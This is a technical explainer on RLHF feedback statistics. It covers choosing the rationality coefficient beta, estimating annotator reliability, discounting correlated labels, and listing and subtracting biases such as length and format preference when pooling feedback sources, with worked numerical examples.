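If a person picks an option worth Δ less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$. When two options differ by one point, the exact probability of choosing the worse one is 38 per cent at $\hat\beta = 0.5$ and 0.7 per cent at $\hat\beta = 5$. A learner that uses $\hat\beta = 5$ therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function.

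Another proposition describes how $\hat\beta$ affects the learner's confidence. At $\hat\beta = 0$, feedback doesn't change the learner's beliefs. As $\hat\beta$ grows, the learner concentrates its belief on the reward functions under which the person's choice was the best available, whether or not she chose well.

The remaining proposition is that if people never make mistakes, the true reward function is a best-fitting explanation at any $\hat\beta$, so a low value does no harm. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim is too strong. If the true rewards of two replies differ by 0.1, a rival reward function in which they differ by 1 makes the correct choice more probable (73 against 52 per cent at $\hat\beta = 1$). A weaker claim is true. At any positive $\hat\beta$, the true reward function makes the choice of someone who never makes mistakes the most probable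 option, so a low value never turns a correct choice into evidence for the opposite preference.

Suppose that a worker with a true β of 0.5 compares ten pairs of replies whose rewards differ by 1. She will get four or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time. If she gets exactly four right, a learner deciding between the true preference and its reverse will favour the reverse, with odds of $e^{2\hat\beta}$ to 1:

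| Assumed β | Odds in favour of the wrong preference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 |

With the two lower values, a little evidence from another source can still correct the error. With the highest, almost nothing can.

Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low value of β when a good estimate is unavailable. That is sensible for a single source, but a team that pools several also needs the sizes of the rewards to match, as in the earlier example of experts and workers. In the simulations, underestimating β barely affected behaviour but left the inferred rewards further from the true ones.

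### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are reliable. A demonstration can carry more information because the person picks one behaviour out of a great many. At low values of β, however, the learner gained more information from comparisons, even though it assigned both kinds of feedback the same coefficient.

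Suppose a team wants to know whether a user likes formal or casual replies. A strongly formal reply is worth 2 to her if she likes formality and −2 if she doesn't, and a strongly casual one is the reverse. There are also ten mildly formal and ten mildly casual replies, worth 0.5 or −0.5. With β = 0.5, a user who writes any of the 22 replies produces one on her preferred side 66 per cent of the time, but it is usually a mild one that someone with the opposite taste would be almost as likely to write. If the team offers her only the two extreme replies, she picks the one she prefers 88 per cent of the time.

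The comparison works so well because the team already knows that formality is the feature that matters. If the user might care about any one of ten features, most comparisons would test a feature she is indifferent to, but a demonstration from her, if she is reliable, can reveal which one she cares about. Ghosal and colleagues analyse a small example of this kind, in which demonstrations become more informative than comparisons once β reaches about 1.

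The coefficient therefore affects what feedback a team should collect as well as how it should interpret the results. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. Using the right values mattered most for choosing the next request, because once the learner asks for comparisons, assuming β = 1 merely underestimates their reliability. In another simulation, the learner assumed β = 10 for every kind of feedback when the true values were 1 or lower, and using the right values mattered more for interpreting the answers. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not a safe general rule.

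### Consistent errors that beta cannot express

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three kinds of consistent error. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, others attended only to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The learner had no model of these errors and could only adjust β.

Fitting β helped when simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or focused on extremes. When they had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner given an exact model of their errors. When demonstrators were optimistic, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret rose as the optimism got stronger.

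The difference depends partly on how well random error can reproduce each fault. The best-fitting β for short-sighted demonstrators was nearly the same for every reward function, so a value estimated in calibration also worked on new tasks. For optimists it varied more, and when the optimism was strong, no combination of β and reward function reproduced their behaviour well. Even with a stable β and a close fit, the learner did worse on extremely short-sighted demonstrators than one that was given a model of the fault, because all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

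An error can also affect one kind of feedback but not another. Optimism distorts a demonstration because the person has to predict what her moves will lead to, but it need not distort a comparison of two finished paths, where she can see what happened. A team therefore has a reason to collect more than one kind of feedback, provided it knows which errors affect each kind.

Suppose that the calibration pairs for the assistant's comparisons differ by one point and that the better reply is the longer one in half of them. Workers pick the better reply 75 per cent of the time when it is longer and 45 per cent of the time when it is shorter. Overall they are right 60 per cent of the time, so the fitted β is 0.41 and they look merely careless. A model with a separate term for length gives β = 0.45 and a push of 0.65 log-odds towards the longer reply, which has the same effect as a 1.4-point advantage.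 The single coefficient misses this push, but the team can find it by splitting the same calibration data by length.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how badly a fixed coefficient, β, can fail. They took questions designed to provoke errors such as the sunk cost fallacy, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. On the larger of their two question sets, a language model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before training and about 1.7 per cent of the time after training with a fixed β. They tried several values from 0.1 to 1.0, and none helped, because no positive β can reverse the sign of an estimate.

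Horter and colleagues then gave each comparison its own coefficient. A second language model estimated the probability *D* that the choice reflected a bias, and β fell as *D* rose:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-k(\theta - D)\big)}$$

θ sets the level of suspicion at which a comparison loses half its weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls. Accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent because the method uses outside knowledge about bias to discard suspect labels. It improved by at most one point for the four types of bias where the second model spotted the biased answer less than 55 per cent of the time. Horter and colleagues also used examples with known answers to tune the formula and to correct the second model where it tended to flag the wrong answer as biased.

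### Estimating the reliability of individual annotators

A single coefficient β for each kind of feedback is still an average over people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient on the easiest. Some of that range would appear even if every annotator had the same β, because people disagree more when two options are close.

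*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical side of the field, describes models that give each annotator their own β. It notes that this may be too simple, because the same person can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Recent models in the survey let β depend on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background, so an accountant's feedback could count for more on tax questions than on poetry.

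Other methods don't need a known reward. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use pairs that several annotators have judged. For each annotator, they estimate the probability of each answer (first reply better, tie, second reply better) given each possible true answer. The algorithm infers the true answers from the votes, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. This can detect someone who calls too many ties or favours whichever reply comes first, but not someone who favours longer replies, because the categories record only the position of a reply. The inferred answers also depend on what annotators agree about. If four out of five prefer long replies, the algorithm will tend to accept their votes and mark the fifth as unreliable.

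Agreement rates have the same weakness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge and annotators made errors independently and at the same rate, each would be right about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. But annotators who share a preference for long answers could agree just as often while being right less often.

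*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay consistent when a question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in reverse order, and across related questions. These checks help find noise, but an annotator who always picks the longer response would pass the repeated-question and reversed-order checks perfectly.

Estimates for individuals are also noisy themselves. *PEBS* (2026) uses a standard remedy called shrinkage, which pulls each annotator's estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when she has given few labels. In its simplest form,

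$$\tilde\beta_j = w_j \hat\beta_j + (1 - w_j)\bar\beta, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_j}$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the group average, $v_j$ is the squared standard error of annotator *j*'s own estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true coefficients between annotators. Suppose that 20 calibration comparisons give someone a β of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.6. If the group averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, her own estimate gets a weight of only 0.2, and the result is 0.96. The τ² here plays the same part as in random-effects pooling. *PEBS* applies shrinkage to a stretch and a shift that adjust a common reward scale to each annotator.

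So far, few studies have compared different kinds of feedback from the same people. Ghosal and colleagues used two kinds from seven people, and Metz and colleagues studied six kinds, but in simulation.

### Counting labels that are not independent

A good estimate of β is not enough if the team counts the same judgement several times. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgements, because if *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, the ranking already implies that *A* beats *C*. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, compared with about 69 billion ways to answer 36 separate yes-or-no questions, so a ranking of nine carries at most about as much information as 18 or 19 such questions.

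When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the pairs of ranked answers into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs. This gives each prompt the same weight whether the annotator ranked four answers or nine, so longer rankings probably get too little weight.

Labels can also be correlated because they come from the same person. The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which would yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but the project hired only about 40 people. To check whether the model had merely learned those people's habits, the researchers trained it on labels from four fifths of the annotators and tested it on labels from the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 per cent, which suggests that individual habits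 had little effect, but the test cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole classrooms or clinics to a treatment, because people in one group tend to respond alike. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, warn that a study which ignores this gets too much weight in a meta-analysis. The usual correction divides the number of observations by the design effect:

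$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the average number of observations in a group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Equivalently, the analyst multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. In their example, 295 children in ten classrooms count as 187 after the correction, with a ρ of only 0.02.

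Suppose that 20 workers made the assistant's 10,000 comparisons, 500 each, and that ρ is 0.05. This value means that the workers' individual shares of long answers vary around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of about 11 points, where chance alone would produce about 2. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or 25.95, so the 10,000 comparisons are worth 385 independent ones. Hiring more people helps far more than buying more labels from the same people:

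| Comparisons | Workers | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 25.95 | 385 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2,501 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 6,897 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many labels from one group match $n_0$ independent ones:

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.05, a single worker needs 57 comparisons to match 15 independent ones, and no number of comparisons is enough to match 20.

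The value of ρ for human feedback is uncertain. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If ρ were 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 would be worth about 48 independent people, but they note that nobody has measured this correlation directly. For language models acting as judges, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated ratings of the same item on one benchmark, so ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

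Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that correlation widens the uncertainty without changing the average error. If working conditions shift a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points, the overall share moves by 3 points whatever ρ is. The assistant's estimate from comparisons stays at +0.40, while its standard error grows from 0.02 to 0.10. Its weight in fixed-effect pooling drops from 97 per cent to just under 60, and the pooled estimate falls from +0.38 to +0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.27. If the careful readers' value of −0.20 is right, the interval still excludes the true value.

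## Listing and sizing the bias in each source

Allowing for correlated labels widened the interval around the assistant's comparisons but left the estimate at +0.40. To correct the estimate, the team has to identify each source's biases and work out their direction and size. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) give a procedure for doing this with medical studies, which they tried on eight studies of an antenatal injection.

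Most systematic reviews grade the quality of their studies, and a team could do the same with its sources. But a grade doesn't show the direction of a bias, as Turner and colleagues point out, and it may depend on features that have nothing to do with bias. If the comparisons got a low grade, the team would know to trust them less, but not that they probably exaggerate the appeal of long answers.

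### Four steps for finding biases

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the target question.
2. Describe an idealized version of each study.
3. List the internal biases by comparing the real study with the idealized one.
4. List the external biases by comparing the idealized study with the target question.

In medicine, the target question specifies a population, two treatments to compare and an outcome. For the assistant, the target question could be how strongly the people who will use it prefer a long answer over a short answer to the same question, after reading both carefully.

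The idealized version of a study has the people, comparison and outcome that the researchers planned, without the flaws in how they carried it out. It doesn't have to be feasible. For the comparisons, the same paid workers would read both answers in full, in random order, with no reason to hurry. For the demonstrations, the same experts would find writing effortless and face no limits. For the corrections, the same editors would be as willing to rewrite an answer as to trim it.

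The idealized version helps separate two explanations for the same result. The workers' lean towards long answers is an internal bias if they would choose the short answer after reading properly, and an external bias if they would still choose the long one but the users would not. More reading time would help with the internal bias, and recruiting different people would help with the external one. Turner and colleagues suggest that a statistician lead on the list of internal biases and a clinician on the list of external ones. At an AI developer, someone who runs the annotation could take the internal list and someone who knows the users could take the external one.

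Turner and colleagues also supply categories of bias to check. Those for internal bias cover differences between the groups at the start, in how they are treated, in who drops out and in how researchers measure the outcome, plus other suspected problems. Dropout has a close parallel in feedback when editors return only the answers they changed, because the corrections then contain no record of the answers they thought were the right length.

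### Additive and proportional bias

Some biases add a fixed amount to an estimate, and others multiply the true effect. If θ is the true reward difference, a source with both kinds gives on average

$$E[y] = \lambda\theta + \delta$$

where δ is the additive bias and λ is the proportional one. An unbiased source has δ = 0 and λ = 1. In medicine, recruiting the treated and untreated groups from different populations causes an additive bias, because the groups would differ even if the treatment did nothing. Giving a higher dose than the one of interest causes a proportional bias, because a useless drug is useless at any dose.

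To classify a bias, the team can suppose that users are indifferent between long and short answers. Hurried workers might still pick the long ones, so that bias is additive. A wrong rationality coefficient only rescales reward differences, so that bias is proportional. As long as λ is positive, only an additive bias can reverse the sign of an estimate, as when a bias of +0.60 turns a true value of −0.20 into the workers' +0.40.

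Turner and colleagues acknowledge that sorting every bias into these two types is a simplification. The word limit in the earlier example, which applied to 60 of the 200 experts, fits neither type. It lowered the log-odds of a long answer by 0.74. The same limit would have lowered the log-odds by 2.3 if 95 per cent of the experts had wanted to write long answers, and by 0.4 if only 10 per cent had.

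### Biases in comparisons

The experiment in which Yang and colleagues reversed which legal answer was longer also measures the effect of length. When twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again with a longer version of the weaker answer, the better answer's share of wins fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of being longer is half that drop, or 13.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 20.5). In log-odds, it is about 0.56.

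That figure includes any real value in the extra analysis, and the longer versions may have differed in other ways. How much longer they were seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better answer between 64 and 71 per cent of the time, whether the gap was under 340 words or over 960. A constant bias towards the longer answer may therefore be a reasonable model.

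*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports a larger figure from MultiPref, an existing public collection of 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators, not counting ties. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.99). This probably overstates the bias, because it counts every win for a longer answer as bias, even when the longer answer deserved to win.

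In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the content fixed by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12, so people slightly preferred answers with less of it. This makes it doubtful that people reward length when the extra words add nothing.

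Structure seems to be an exception to that average. In the same experiment, reward models strongly favoured the structured versions but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. In 2,500 pairs of existing preference data, people chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was structured, which is 0.64 in log-odds. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent, or 0.18 in log-odds. Ferrara and colleagues found a stronger preference in MultiPref, where answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, beat those without it with log-odds of 0.98. Formatted answers may also have been better in other ways, so these figures have the same weakness as the one for length.

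A habit of picking whichever answer comes first is easier to handle. If the interface shuffles the answers, the habit favours neither long nor short ones, though it makes the choices less informative. It becomes an additive bias only if one kind of answer, such as the long one, usually comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that language models acting as judges favour the first position and, on average, prefer longer answers more than people do. A team should not assume that people have the same habits to the same degree.

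### Biases in demonstrations, corrections and critiques

What a person writes as a demonstration may fall short of what she wanted because of limited skill, a small text box or the effort of typing. The team could measure the effect of typing by randomly assigning half of its experts to write an answer and the other half to choose among finished drafts. If 42 per cent of the writers and 50 per cent of the choosers end up with a long answer, writing has an additive bias of about −0.32 on the log-odds scale. This works only if the long and short drafts are equally good.

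Corrections tend to stay close to the system's first attempt, because an editor may stop after fixing the worst problems. In *Beemo*, the average length of the edited answers was about halfway between the model's and the human writers'. If the editors wanted answers as short as the human ones, they made only half of the change they wanted, and λ would be about 0.5. *Beemo* did not ask them what length they wanted, so this is a guess. The assistant's estimate uses only the direction of each change, so it is less sensitive to edits that stop early. It can still have an additive bias towards short answers, because deleting a paragraph is easier than writing one.

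A critique covers only what the critic noticed. Suppose a spelling mistake and a factual error do equal harm, but critics mark 80 per cent of spelling mistakes and only 30 per cent of factual errors. A learner that treats unmarked text as good will give the factual error three eighths of the weight of the spelling mistake. The team can measure this bias by planting known faults in answers and counting how many the critics find.

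In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers also scored answers against rubrics, lists of criteria that experts had written for each task. The better answer got the higher score only 54.2 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 66.9 per cent for direct comparisons. On individual criteria, about three quarters of the results were ties. Yang and colleagues note that extra scores cannot fix a rubric that leaves out what makes one answer better, because every lawyer who uses it makes the same omission. But some of the gap may come from answer length. In the 300 repeated pairs, the estimated win rate with length balanced was 57.0 per cent, not far above the rubrics' 54.2 per cent.

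### Annotators unlike the intended users

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list four ways in which a study can differ from its target: the people, the setting, the treatment and the outcome. Differences between people cause bias only if they are related to the effect of interest. For example, if a supplier's workers are younger than the assistant's users, the age difference biases estimates of the preference for longer or shorter answers only if that preference varies with age.

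Suppose that native speakers choose the more idiomatic of two replies 70 per cent of the time and other people choose it 40 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the workers but only half of the users are native speakers, the workers will choose the idiomatic reply 64 per cent of the time and the users 55 per cent. The external bias is 9 percentage points, or 0.37 in log-odds. The team can remove it by weighting each group of workers by that group's share of the users, but only if the workers include enough people from every group and the groups capture the differences that affect people's choices.

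A source can also measure the wrong outcome. *Preferred, Not Safer* reports that answers people preferred tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long descriptions of clinical cases. If the target question concerns safety, preferences are a biased measure of it even when the raters are the intended users.

The completed checklist for feedback looks like this:

| Bias | Internal or external | Usual type | Measured size in log-odds |
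|---|---|---|---|
| Skill or interface limits a demonstration | Internal | Additive, or neither type | No figure |
| Length sways a comparison | Internal, unless people value the length | Additive | 0.56 (Yang and colleagues, experiment); 0.99 (Ferrara and colleagues, existing data) |
| Format sways a comparison | Internal, unless people value the format | Additive | 0.64 (Bharadwaj and colleagues, existing data); 0.98 (Ferrara and colleagues, existing data) |
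| Order sways a comparison | Internal | Additive if the order is not random | No figure for people |
| A correction stays close to the first attempt | Internal | Proportional | No figure |
| A critique covers only what the critic noticed | Internal | Proportional | No figure |
| Annotators differ from users | External | Additive or proportional | No figure |

Someone may have measured a bias even if its row has no figure, so a team should search for studies of its own kind of task before asking anyone to guess how large the bias is.

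The list also needs to be as complete as possible. In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues planted two biases in simulated annotators but specified only one in their method. The other stayed in the trained model, and the method removed only part of the specified bias. A program can help suggest biases to list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scores one answer above another. They tested each reason by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For between 38 and 48 per cent of the proposals, both changes moved the score as expected. A team could run this on a reward model trained on its own comparisons, but people would have to decide which features are biases, and the changes in score would not measure the size of the bias in the human judgements.

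### Why more labels cannot reveal a shared bias

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how annotators' biases differ but not how large the average bias is. Suppose three annotators favour formatted answers over otherwise identical plain ones, with log-odds of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If formatting is worth nothing, these numbers are their biases. If it is worth 0.8, their biases are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. Both explanations predict the same votes, so more votes from the same people won't distinguish between them.

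Differences between annotators are easier to learn, as long as shared comparisons link the annotators. In a simulation with 60 annotators, the estimated biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted ones. A team can use ordinary labels to find the annotators who favour length most, but it needs other information, such as expert judgement, calibration tasks or past measurements, to tell how far the group as a whole is from the users.

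### Asking assessors for a range

For each internal additive bias, Turner and colleagues ask assessors what effect a study might appear to find because of that bias if the treatment had no effect and there were no random error. For each external additive bias, they ask what effect an idealized version of the study might find if the true effect in the target question were zero. The assistant's team could ask what preference a source might still show because of a given bias if users were indifferent to length.

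The assessor gives a range that she thinks is twice as likely to contain the true value as not, or a 67 per cent range. Turner and colleagues chose this level because people judge moderate ranges better than nearly certain ones. They suggest that assessors first rate the bias as low, medium or high in each direction, with boundaries between the categories at about 0.1 and 0.36 on the log scale. A bias of 0.36 turns an even split into 59 to 41. The lawyers' 0.56 for length is above that boundary, so it would be high if all of it were bias.

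A range from *L* to *U* gives the bias a mean and a standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{L+U}{2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{U-L}{2}$$

This works because a normal distribution has about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean. For a proportional bias, assessors mark the most likely multiplier and a 67 per cent range around it, and the same formulas apply to the logarithms of the limits.

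The assistant's assessors might give these invented ranges:

| Source | Bias | 67% range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Hurried readers favour length | +0.1 to +0.9 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
| Comparisons | Workers differ from users | −0.2 to +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrations | Writing takes effort | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrations | Experts need less explanation than users | −0.3 to +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
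| Corrections | Cutting is easier than adding | −0.3 to +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Corrections | Editors differ from users | −0.2 to +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The range for hurried readers is wide because the evidence is mixed. The lawyers' 0.56 is near the middle, the 0.99 from MultiPref is probably too high, and the rewritten answers suggest that the bias could be close to zero.

If the biases within a source are independent, their means add and so do their variances. The total bias is then +0.5 for the comparisons (standard deviation 0.45), −0.4 for the demonstrations (0.28), and −0.1 for the corrections (0.28). Independence is a convenient but sometimes poor assumption. Experts and editors may both like brevity more than users do, so an assessor who underestimates this preference in one group will probably underestimate it in the other. Turner and colleagues warn that ignoring such links between studies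 makes the adjustment too mild.

Their assessors discussed the checklists together but marked the ranges alone, so that nobody could dominate. Turner and colleagues recommend four or five assessors. For each study, one person spent at least three hours on the checklist, and each assessor spent at least an hour preparing and about an hour marking the ranges. With four assessors, that is at least 11 hours of work per source, which is little compared with the work of collecting 10,000 comparisons.

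Assessors should not base their bias ranges on a study's result. Everyone on the assistant's team knows that the comparisons favour long answers and the experts' answers don't, so they may choose ranges that make the sources agree. The agreement would then wrongly look like evidence for those ranges. People outside the team could avoid this by setting the ranges from a description of how the team collected each source, without seeing the results.

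### Calibration tasks and past measurements

A calibration task replaces some of this judgement with data. The team could prepare 100 pairs of equally good answers that differ in length and mix them into the workers' normal tasks. If the workers pick the longer answer 64 times, the bias is +0.58 with a standard error of 0.21. If the team allows another 0.2 because real questions may differ from the calibration ones, the standard deviation becomes 0.29, which is still smaller than the assessors' 0.4. But someone has to decide that the answers in each pair are equally good, and if that person likes brevity, the task will overstate the workers' preference for length. Calibration against a fixed scoring guide also measures only internal bias, since the guide may not match what users want.

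Past measurements of bias are useful if they show how it varies between studies. The medical studies that Turner and colleagues reviewed in 2009 reported only the average bias and its uncertainty. In *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021), Zurovac, Cook and colleagues report both the average and the spread, though for social policy, mostly education. They collected 39 studies that had compared an observational estimate with a randomized trial of the same programme. They treated the difference as the bias and measured it in standard deviations of the outcome.

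The eight designs are the possible combinations of three features: a measurement of the outcome before the programme began (a pretest), a comparison group from the same area, and adjustment for a wide range of other characteristics. With none of these features, the mean bias was −0.34 and its standard deviation across estimates was 0.55. With all three, the mean was 0.00 and the standard deviation was 0.06. Studies with only a pretest also had a mean of 0.00, but their standard deviation was 0.15, so an analyst who compared only the means would wrongly trust these two designs equally.

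The spread is hard to estimate even with 39 studies. Zurovac and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the same data to calculate the chance that a new estimate from the best design would have a bias below 0.10. The chance was 69 per cent under one model and 99 per cent under the other. The model with the lower figure allowed for more sources of variation. The designs also came from different sets of studies, which may explain some of the differences between the designs.

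A similar project for feedback could vary whether workers have a minimum reading time, whether the answers in a pair have similar lengths and whether the interface hides formatting. Researchers would compare each version with careful judgements from the intended users and publish the mean and spread of the difference. These estimates would help most with internal biases. External biases depend on the target question, so Turner and colleagues doubt that past studies will help much in estimating them. The team would still have to judge or measure how its experts and editors differ from its users.

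### The objection that the numbers are subjective

The ranges are opinions, and a team that dislikes the pooled answer could keep changing them until it gets another. Turner and colleagues accept that using judgement this way may be controversial, but they argue that reviewers make even stronger judgements when they exclude some studies on somewhat arbitrary grounds and treat the rest as perfect. Leaving bias out of the calculation is the same as entering a range of 0 to 0 in every row of the assistant's table. For the comparisons, a team that does this is assuming with certainty that hurried workers don't favour long answers, which is hard to defend given the measurements above.

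This reply is a convincing defence of including bias, but it doesn't show that any particular range is right. Assessors can share a blind spot, so their agreement may be weak evidence that a range is right. When Turner and colleagues repeated their antenatal analysis with each assessor's ranges separately, the odds ratios were between 0.25 and 0.31, but the four assessors were the paper's own authors. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues recommend that the people affected approve the assessors in advance, and that the checklists and ranges then be made public. Someone who thinks +0.1 to +0.9 is too harsh on the assistant's workers can enter a different range and see whether the decision about length changes.

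## Pooling with the biases subtracted

Once the team has a mean and a standard deviation for the bias in each source, it can pool the sources with two changes to inverse-variance weighting. It subtracts the expected bias from each estimate, and it adds the variance of the bias to the estimate's sampling variance. If source *i* has the estimate $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$, and its total bias has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the bias-adjusted estimate is

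$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \mu_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}}$$

Turner and colleagues use this estimator for additive biases. Subtracting each source's estimated bias corrects for systematic error, and the extra variance reduces the weight of sources whose bias is uncertain. A source with a large bias can keep most of its weight if the team knows the size of that bias precisely.

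The between-source variance τ² now covers only the disagreement that the listed biases don't explain. The team estimates it from *Q* as in random-effects pooling, but with the shifted estimates and the wider variances. Turner and colleagues use τ² to judge how well the adjustment worked, because a perfect adjustment would leave no heterogeneity. The formula uses only means and variances, so the biases don't have to follow a normal distribution.

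### The reward for added length

Suppose the team wants to know how much reward, in log-odds, an extra 100 words adds to an answer to an open question. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Source | Estimate (standard error) | Bias mean (standard deviation) | Adjusted estimate (standard error) | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.30 (0.22) | 71% | 42% |
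| Demonstrations | 0.20 (0.20) | 0 (0.15) | 0.20 (0.25) | 18% | 33% |
| Corrections | 0.10 (0.25) | −0.05 (0.15) | 0.15 (0.29) | 11% | 25% |

The three ways of pooling give different answers:

| Method | Pooled estimate (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.31 to 0.64 |
| Random-effects | 0.35 (0.17) | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| Bias-adjusted | 0.23 (0.14) | −0.05 to 0.51 |

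The team would conclude from either standard method that users want longer answers. After the adjustment, longer answers still look slightly better, but the interval includes zero. The adjusted estimates are also close together, with *Q* falling from 5.7 to 0.2 and the estimate of τ² at zero.

Both changes affect the result. If the team only widens the variances, the pooled estimate drops from 0.47 to 0.34. Subtracting the biases as well lowers it to 0.23. If the team only subtracts the biases, the estimate is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.08. That interval, from 0.10 to 0.43, is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the assessors' best guesses.

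Buying more comparisons now helps very little. Even an unlimited number would reduce the pooled standard error only from 0.145 to 0.138, because the uncertainty about the bias would remain. A calibration task that halved that uncertainty, from 0.20 to 0.10, would reduce the pooled standard error to 0.113. Under fixed-effect pooling, unlimited comparisons would have produced an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of zero.

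Proportional biases need a division as well. If a source measures λθ + δ, the team subtracts the mean of δ and divides by the mean of λ:

$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{y_i - \bar\delta_i}{\bar\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{s_i^2 + \sigma_{\delta i}^2 + \theta^2\sigma_{\lambda i}^2}{\bar\lambda_i^2}$$

The variance depends on θ, which is unknown, so Turner and colleagues use the estimate in its place. Suppose the editors make only half of the change they want, so that λ is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The adjusted estimate from the corrections then rises from 0.15 to 0.30, but its standard error doubles to 0.59. The corrections' share of the weight falls from 25 to 7 per cent, and the pooled estimate becomes 0.26.

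The team can now return to whether users prefer long answers to short ones. Subtracting the expected biases, which come from the assessors' ranges, changes the estimates from +0.40, −0.30 and −0.20 to −0.10, +0.10 and −0.10. The total biases have standard deviations of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.28, where the 0.45 combines 0.4 for hurried reading with 0.2 for differences between workers and users. With a standard error of 0.10 for the comparisons, which allows for repeated labels from the same workers, the pooled estimate is −0.01 and its interval runs from −0.42 to 0.40. This interval includes the careful readers' value of −0.20, but also a clear preference for long answers. A second supplier's batch of comparisons, which raised the random-effects result to +0.26, moves this estimate only to −0.03, because the formula subtracts the same expected bias from the new batch.

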